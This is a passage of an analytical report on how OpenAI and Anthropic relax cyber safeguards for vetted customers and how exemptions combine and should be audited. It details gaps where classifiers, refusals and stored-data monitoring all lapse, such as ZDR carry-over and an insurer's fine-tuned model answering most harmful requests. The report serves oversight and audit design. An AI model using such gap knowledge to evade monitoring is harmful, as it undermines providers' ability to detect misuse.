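Enabling a Daybreak project does not change how long OpenAI keeps prompts. A Daybreak customer who wants ZDR has to request it separately for the exact API organisation and endpoint.

If a customer gets both exemptions, OpenAI adds protection elsewhere. A GPT-6 Cyber project with ZDR generally needs Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns in records that the customer holds. For its High and Critical models, OpenAI limits any organisation's access after repeated warning signs, and it also blocks individual suspicious requests from ZDR organisations. This is a sensible exchange, because a provider with no record to review later has more reason to act at once. OpenAI does not clearly extend the Private Safety Processing requirement to GPT-5.6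 Cyber. A customer approved separately for Red and ZDR could therefore use that model with weaker classifiers, weaker refusals and no stored record.

Naming users also helps when something goes wrong. If a customer labels each user's requests with a separate identifier, OpenAI can suspend only the user responsible, after human review and warnings. Without these identifiers, it may suspend the whole organisation.

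Individual Blue users need a hardware security key and OpenAI's strictest account settings. They can lose approval if they turn those settings off or have no qualifying key left, and turning the settings back on does not automatically restore access. Someone who loses every key and recovery code may permanently lose the whole account, which would be a serious loss for an independent researcher.

OpenAI also found a technical fault in how it verified individuals for Blue. It removed access from the affected accounts and asked their owners to apply again. OpenAI doesn't describe the fault or say how many accounts it affected, so it is unclear whether anyone unsuitable gained access. If someone did, Blue's design limited the damage on GPT-5.6 Sol, which still refused almost all the advanced requests in OpenAI's test.

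### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

On 6 October 2026, Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program from one level of access to three. Defense Access covers malware analysis, incident response and similar work, and individuals can apply for it. Red Team Access covers authorised attacks and exploit development. Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids, flight software and transfers between banks, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government.

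All three tiers include the same Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, but a higher tier changes how much the safeguards block. Every tier bars mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose. The programme does not change safeguards outside cybersecurity, including those for biology.

If an applicant requests a high tier but qualifies only for a lower one, Anthropic grants the lower one while it reviews the rest of the application. This makes careful review less burdensome, because a firm can begin its defensive work within days.

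A penetration-testing firm can support its application for Red Team Access with one proof in its own name, such as an industry accreditation or a recent credit for reporting a flaw to CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. Accreditation is stronger evidence because it would be hard for a front company to get, while a capable criminal group could find a flaw and report it properly. A small firm with no such proof needs at least a year's business registration, two certified testers, public information about its services, and a recent client reference or redacted document.

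Red Team Access allows up to 75 people and Specialized Access up to 25. Every administrator of the organisation counts toward the limit, and if the customer exceeds it, all of its workspaces in Claude Console lose their access until it removes someone. Customers can add only people from the team named in the application. Anthropic asks an in-house team for its name, leader and approximate size, so it knows more about the team than about the individuals in it.

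In Claude Console, where customers manage their API use, administrators assign Defense Access to a workspace other than the default one. Enterprise customers assign it to a role. On Team plans, however, it switches on automatically for every user, a much broader group than a named security team.

The rules for API keys are unusually strict. Red Team and Specialized workspaces work only with API keys turned off. Defense Access currently allows keys that expire within seven days, so a thief who copies one has at most a week to use it. From 15 December 2026, it will not allow keys at all. The Console enforces these rules by keeping a workspace inactive until it complies. For background checks and company-controlled devices, however, Anthropic asks the customer to attest that the controls are in place, and an impostor would attest falsely.

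### From no ZDR to ZDR by carry-over

In April 2026, Anthropic's application form, *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations with zero data retention (ZDR) from the programme. By July, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* said they could join, but only through a separate workspace with retention turned on. Both rules required a record wherever Anthropic weakened the classifiers. The July rule was better designed because a bank could have its malware work logged and keep ZDR for everything else.

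By December, Anthropic had added an exception to its default retention requirement. An organisation with a retention exemption for Claude Fable or Mythos models can use ZDR for internal work on every model in the programme.

A bank might obtain the temporary exemption so that its staff can use Fable 5.2 on clients' documents. Anthropic keeps the real-time classifiers running under that exemption. If the bank's red team later gets Red Team Access, Anthropic weakens the cyber classifiers for the team, and the exemption carries over, so the team can also work without retention. The exemption the bank got for Fable then also covers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with reduced blocking.

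The carry-over therefore relaxes two safeguards at once. The cyber classifiers block less, and stored-data monitoring has no text to review. Classifiers for other subjects don't change, and neither do the programme's barred uses, the account check, the seat limits or the key rules. The model may still refuse some requests, though Anthropic doesn't say whether the tiers change the model's refusal training. Anthropic can also still suspend the customer. If it keeps the classifiers' results, as it does under its ordinary ZDR agreements, it can see how often the team triggers them, but not whose servers the team is attacking.

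This combination takes two decisions, which is safer than requiring only one. But whoever approved the bank's retention exemption was assessing a customer with full classifiers, and Anthropic doesn't say that anyone reconsiders the exemption when the classifiers change. Anthropic could fix this with little effort by having the programme's reviewer ask why the red team's own prompts need zero data retention (ZDR).

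The exemptions are linked even more closely on Amazon Bedrock. The programme normally requires people to review requests that software flags, but Bedrock does not yet support this, so for now Anthropic admits only Bedrock customers who already have a retention exemption. Companies without one can't join even if they are willing to be monitored, and every company that joins has both exemptions. Anthropic plans to admit customers who use Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, where the monitoring is automated.

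### The two programmes compared

| | OpenAI's Daybreak | Anthropic's programme |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time classifiers | Weakened for cyber work | Weakened for cyber work |
| Refusal training | Weakened in the Cyber models, which need Red | Not stated; some refusals continue |
| Stored-data monitoring | Stays unless OpenAI separately approves ZDR | Stays unless the customer has a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos |
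| Control added if ZDR applies | Blocking of single requests; Private Safety Processing for GPT-6 Cyber | None stated |
| How access starts | Administrator enables it; many requests must also select it | Administrator assigns it; automatic on individual and Team plans |
| Limit on people | Approved users, with no number stated | 75 for Red Team, 25 for Specialized, none by default for Defense |
| Keys and logins | Hardware key for individuals; single sign-on for Red; address list for GPT-6 Cyber | Short-lived API keys or none; phishing-resistant login for the higher tiers |
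| Work for outside clients | Separate partner programme | Separate approval for each service |
| End date | None stated | None stated |

Each programme has one route that makes it too easy for a customer to lose two safeguards. Daybreak Red can remove the classifier and the model's refusals, but OpenAI normally keeps the record. Anthropic's carry-over can remove the classifier and the record, which is more worrying. However, it affects fewer customers because it applies only to internal work by organisations that already have the retention exemption, and the exemption for Fable is temporary.

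OpenAI handles the combination with ZDR better, at least for GPT-6 Cyber, because it names a control that makes up for the missing record. Anthropic sets firmer limits on keys and numbers of people. A provider could adopt both approaches, since neither depends on the other.

Neither company publishes an end date for its grants. Both can withdraw access, and under its hardware-key rule OpenAI removes individuals whose security lapses. But a firm approved for a three-month project could apparently keep the exemption for years if its accounts stay secure.

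### A security firm that asks for everything

Suppose a firm with 60 employees tests the networks of hospitals and banks. It uses one form to request access without classifiers, a model that doesn't refuse, zero data retention (ZDR) and fine-tuning, all for its 60 employees and the three years of its contract.

The provider asks the firm to record every blocked request for two weeks, and the firm reports 200. Classifiers blocked 160 of them, during malware analysis and routine checks of known exploits. The model refused another 30, all from three senior testers who build chains of exploits. The remaining ten were for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system until it stops working, and the provider bars those for everyone.

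The list doesn't include reasons for the ZDR and fine-tuning requests, so the reviewer asks the firm for them. Two of the firm's clients don't allow its suppliers to store the clients' data. The firm wants fine-tuning only to make the model write reports in its house style. Putting two old reports in the prompt can do that, so the provider refuses fine-tuning and offers three projects.

| Project | People | Safeguards relaxed | Compensating controls | Length |
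|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and malware analysis | 25 named staff | Cyber classifier | Stored records with extra review | Six months |
| Exploit chains | Three senior testers | Cyber classifier and refusals | Stored records with extra review; no API keys | Three months |
| Reports for the two clients | Eight named staff | Stored-data monitoring | Stricter classifiers; ordinary model | One year |

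A different reviewer decides on each project and asks for different evidence. The first asks for the firm's registration and a signed contract for a test, the second for the three testers' certificates and a redacted report of earlier work, and the third for the clause in the clients' contracts. A front company would have to forge all of these, though a well-funded one might manage it. Because the firm works for clients, the provider also checks that only the firm's own staff prompt the model and that clients receive finished reports.

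The invented miss rates from the earlier calculation (10% for refusal training, 5% for the classifier, and 20% for monitoring, or 5% with extra review) give a rough estimate of the benefit. Under the firm's original request, a thief with the firm's login would face none of the three layers and always succeed. With separate exemptions, even if each relaxed layer counts as completely removed, the thief would succeed 0.5% of the time in the testing project and 5% in the exploit project. In the reports project, the figure is 0.5% before counting any benefit from the stricter classifiers.

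This means more administration and some lost work for the firm. Its testers can't put the two clients' data into either testing project, because the provider stores those prompts. They could replace names and network addresses with placeholders if the contracts allow it, or use a system that keeps the records in the firm's own storage. If neither is possible, they have to test those two clients' networks without the model. The provider needs three reviewers, where one salesperson might otherwise have approved the whole form.

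After three months, the exploit project comes up for renewal. Only one of the three senior testers has used the more permissive model, so the provider renews that person's access and lets the other two testers' access lapse. Either of them can reapply with a new example of a task that the ordinary model refuses.

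## Auditing exemptions once they are granted

The security firm's exemptions matched its work when the provider approved them. A year later, some testers may have left, the clients may have changed and newer models may have come out. STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, which reproduces NIST's catalogue of security controls, cites this kind of change as the reason to review privileges periodically. An audit also has to check the combined effect of exemptions that were approved separately, since the approvers may not have considered it.

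### How exemptions accumulate

Some exemptions remain in place after they are no longer needed because nobody reexamines them. If a renewal form shows only last year's approval, the easiest choice is to renew the exemption.

Some exemptions spread to people and projects that nobody assessed. If an administrator turns off a content filter for a whole organisation to help one team, the filter may also be off for every project created later. A developer may copy an exempt project along with its settings. A bank that buys a payments company may add the company's staff to its exempt account, although the provider vetted only the bank.

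Old agreements can also carry over to new models, especially if they grant zero retention on all current and future ones.

One customer may have different terms with two providers. A hospital that uses Claude both directly from Anthropic and through Amazon has separate retention settings with each company. Withdrawing an exemption from the Anthropic account may leave the Amazon exemption in place, and an auditor who sees only one company's records will miss any exemption granted by the other.

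### A register of live exemptions

The audit starts with a register of the safeguards actually removed for each account, since the exemption table showed only what each status can remove. Each entry records the account, project and model, whether requests come directly or through a cloud platform, and which safeguard layer was relaxed. It also lists the approver, the evidence, the end date and any compensating control.

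The provider should build the register from its systems' live settings and then look for the matching approvals. A setting without an approval may be a forgotten internal flag. If an approval has no matching setting, the customer probably never used the exemption, so the provider can withdraw it with little disruption.

The next step is to determine which layers act on each account's requests. A layer works only if it is on at the platform, organisation, project and model levels. A customer with three projects, four models and two routes has 24 combinations to check, so the checking has to be done by software. The software must also account for layers that depend on each other, such as monitoring that relies on a filter's scores.

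This register covers four invented customers.

| Customer and route | Exemptions on file | Refusal training | Real-time classifier | Stored-data monitoring | Last review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's red team, direct | Reduced cyber blocking; records in the bank's storage | Working | Weakened | Replaced | May 2026 |
| Hospital, direct | Zero retention | Working | Working | Removed | January 2025 |
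| Games company's moderators, direct | Classifier and refusals relaxed for one subject | Weakened | Weakened | Working | August 2026 |
| Insurer, through a cloud platform | Zero retention | Removed | Removed | Removed | Never |

The insurer has only one exemption on file, but it has no working safeguards. The platform's filter was off by default, and the insurer never turned it on. In 2025 the insurer fine-tuned a model on its insurance claims. Nobody tested the model at the time, and it answers 47 of 50 harmful test requests. In March 2026 the insurer asked to keep its data in its own country, and the regional storage came with zero data retention.

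The insurer ended up with no safeguards, although nobody at the provider decided that it should. An auditor who ranked customers by their number of exemptions would have started with the bank or the games company. The provider can easily fix this by turning the filter for attack code back on. The insurer uses the model to sort claims and has no need for attack code, so it would hardly notice the change.

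### Testing the register

The register records how the system should handle a customer's requests. To check whether it handles them that way, the auditor sends harmless test requests from the exempted account, with the customer's permission. A new test account is a poor substitute because it may lack an old setting that causes the system to depart from the register.

To test the classifier, the provider can program it to treat a chosen nonsense phrase as an attack, much as antivirus makers use a harmless test file. This shows whether the classifier is connected to the account, but not how well it recognises real attacks. To test refusals, the auditor can ask several times for an exploit against a product that doesn't exist. To test monitoring, the auditor can spread an invented attack over several sessions and see whether the system links them.

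The auditor should send the same requests from an exempt account and an ordinary one. If both accounts get answers, the auditor learns nothing about the exemption.

One such test from a contractor's account in May 2025 would probably have exposed the flag that switched off Anthropic's biological classifiers for eleven months. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US standards, intelligence and cybersecurity agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, supports this kind of testing. Its ten voluntary practices include validating and securing monitors, but it concerns AI agents that take significant actions without instructions rather than customers who misuse a model.

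The auditor then checks that alerts reach someone able to act, by timing how long the system takes to flag the test, how long a person takes to read the alert, and how long that person takes to suspend a test account. At least one test should take place on a weekend, with no warning to the staff who receive alerts. If the bank gets the alerts and the provider can suspend accounts, the auditor has to test both. There is no settled rule about who should respond. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work, so for now the register should name the person responsible for responding.

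The last test is to withdraw one exemption briefly, with the customer's agreement, and check whether the others remain. If the provider restores the classifier for the games company's moderators and the model also starts refusing again, one setting controls both exemptions. If the provider ends the hospital's zero retention and still has no record of its use, something else is blocking the monitoring, perhaps an older contract.

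Exemptions that survive this test are technically separate, though they may still rest on the same evidence about the customer.

### The nuclear maintenance rule

Nuclear plants have long faced a similar problem, because operators have to take safety equipment out of service to maintain it. A plant with two backup pumps can repair one while the other remains available. If the second pump is already out of service, the same repair leaves the plant with no backup pump.

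Under US rule 10 CFR 50.65(a)(4), nuclear plant operators must "assess and manage the increase in risk" that may result from maintenance before they begin it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance, *Assessing and Managing Risk Before Maintenance Activities at Nuclear Power Plants*, quotes this requirement, which also covers routine equipment tests and tests after a repair.

The rule followed a report by NRC staff (1997) that inspections had found many combinations of out-of-service equipment that operators had never assessed, including some that significantly increased risk. In *Monitoring the Effectiveness of Maintenance at Nuclear Power* (1998), the NRC proposed requiring operators to assess the cumulative effect of all out-of-service equipment before starting any job. A related NRC paper (1998) argued that the requirement should cover all planned maintenance because leaving out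 planned repairs would be imprudent.

The rule took effect in November 2000. It does not cap how many systems may be out of service at once, so it supports a check on combinations more than a one-layer limit.

### A check before the second exemption

A provider could adapt the rule into four steps, which it would complete before approving any further exemption for a customer:

1. List every layer that is already missing or weakened on the affected requests, whatever the cause. The NRC intends its rule to cover work that may take equipment out of service inadvertently. The equivalents here are filters that are off by default and refusals that tuning has damaged.
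2. Estimate an attacker's chance of success with the old and new exemptions together.
3. Reduce the added risk by narrowing the new exemption, suspending the earlier one or adding a control that does the missing layer's job. If none of these is enough, refuse.
4. Record the decision and what would invalidate it, such as a new model or a classifier outage.

The second step matters because an exemption adds more risk when other layers are already missing, as the earlier calculation showed. Assuming the same miss rates, zero retention raised an attacker's chance of success on the insurer's account from 20% to 100%. A check in March 2026 would have caught this if it had included the filter and the tuned model.

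The inspection manual from NRC (2026) treats an inadequate risk assessment and a failure to manage risk as separate failings. By that standard, a provider that calculates the added risk of an exemption but approves it with no new control has still failed to manage that risk.

The commission also checks the work itself. Under NRC's *Maintenance Risk Assessments and Emergent Work Control* (2000), inspectors sampled about five to eight maintenance activities before the work began. An auditor could sample pending exemptions in the same way to see whether reviewers follow the four steps. But a small random sample would probably miss rare accounts with no protection. If 2% of exempt accounts have no working safeguard, a sample of eight has only about a 15% chance of including one, so the auditor should use the register to choose which accounts to test.

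### Where the comparison fails

The biggest difference is again that attackers can choose to target customers who have exemptions, whereas repairing a backup pump doesn't make the main pump fail. Keeping an exemption short reduces a provider's risk, as finishing a repair quickly does for a plant, but it helps less if a thief already has the customer's key and is waiting for the exemption to begin.

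Maintenance also makes the equipment more reliable and normally ends with its return to service, whereas an exemption does not improve the safeguard and may have no end date. Syfert's *10 C.F.R. § 53.715* reproduces another US nuclear rule that imposes the same duty and also requires operators to evaluate their preventive maintenance at least every 24 months. That interval would be far too long for exemptions, because a provider may release several new models in that time.

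Plant operators can estimate risk from long records of equipment failures, but AI providers have no comparable record of attacks by exempt customers, so their estimates will be rough. Providers can still rank combinations of exemptions by risk, and a reviewer doesn't need a precise figure to see that a customer is about to lose its last safeguard.

An exemption affects only one customer's requests, while a missing pump affects the whole plant. The provider can also usually restore a filter much faster than an operator can reassemble a pump.

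### What an auditor can hold a provider to

The provider's own terms are the easiest standard to apply. If they require 30 days' retention by default, every account without retained records needs an approval on file. Outside standards are less useful because they cover vetted users and reduced safeguards but hardly cover customers with several exemptions.

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote the safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Companies that sign the code can use it to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. According to the European Commission, the chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. SCL reported in *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* that the underlying rules would become enforceable in 2026 for new models and 2027 for existing ones.

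The chapter gives limiting access to vetted users as an example of a safeguard, but it doesn't say that vetting justifies removing other safeguards. Its clearest requirement for reduced safeguards is that independent evaluators must normally get access to the version with the fewest safety measures.

The chapter's most useful provision for an auditor requires a provider to give the EU's AI Office a report describing each version of a model on the market, including differences in safeguards. The chapter counts versions with different safeguards as part of the model, so the report should probably cover a tier with weaker classifiers. The provider must also consider how far its safeguards have been "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted", and keep track of key decisions about reducing risk. Granting an exemption that leaves a customer with no working safeguards is arguably such a decision.

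The chapter requires access checks at least every six months, but only for people and software with access to unreleased model parameters (the weights). It sets no review date for customers' exemptions.

The main U.S. guidance on misuse is the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also known as NIST AI 800-1. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* describes it as a second draft of voluntary practices. Whether a final version followed is unconfirmed. The draft suggests giving vetted safety researchers models with fewer safeguards and documenting how they get access.

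It also links greater access to greater oversight. For chemical and biological capabilities with serious potential for harm, it suggests checking a user's institution and adding "enhanced monitoring". Neither document explicitly advises against combining weaker blocking with zero retention, though this suggestion comes closest. The U.S. AI Safety Institute also advises developers to consider retesting a model after adding safeguards, but gives no similar advice for when they remove safeguards for a customer.

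NIST's access controls come closest to requiring a regular review of exemptions. Cloudaware's *AC-6(7) Least Privilege* reproduces a control that requires organisations to review users' privileges and remove those they can't justify. The organisation chooses how often to review and which users to include, so a provider could leave customers out. G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53* reproduces another, AC-2(7), which requires organisations to monitor privileged roles and revoke access when a role is no longer appropriate. Both controls concern what users may do in a system, so whether they cover an exemption from a classifier is a matter of interpretation.

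| Question | EU code, safety chapter | AI 800-1 draft | AC-2(7) and AC-6(7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should the provider document versions with fewer safeguards? | Yes, in its report to the AI Office | Yes, for each deployment | Not covered |
| Should it check a second exemption against the first? | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Should a customer's exemption have an end date? | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered, but access ends when no longer appropriate |
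| Should it review customers' exemptions regularly? | Not covered | Not covered | Yes, if they count as privileges |

A provider can fill these gaps by making its own commitment. Under the EU code, each signatory writes a framework describing how it manages serious risks, and must assess at least every 12 months whether it has followed that framework. The assessment must include any failures and the reasons for them. A provider that added the check on second exemptions to its framework would therefore have to report and explain each time it skipped the check.
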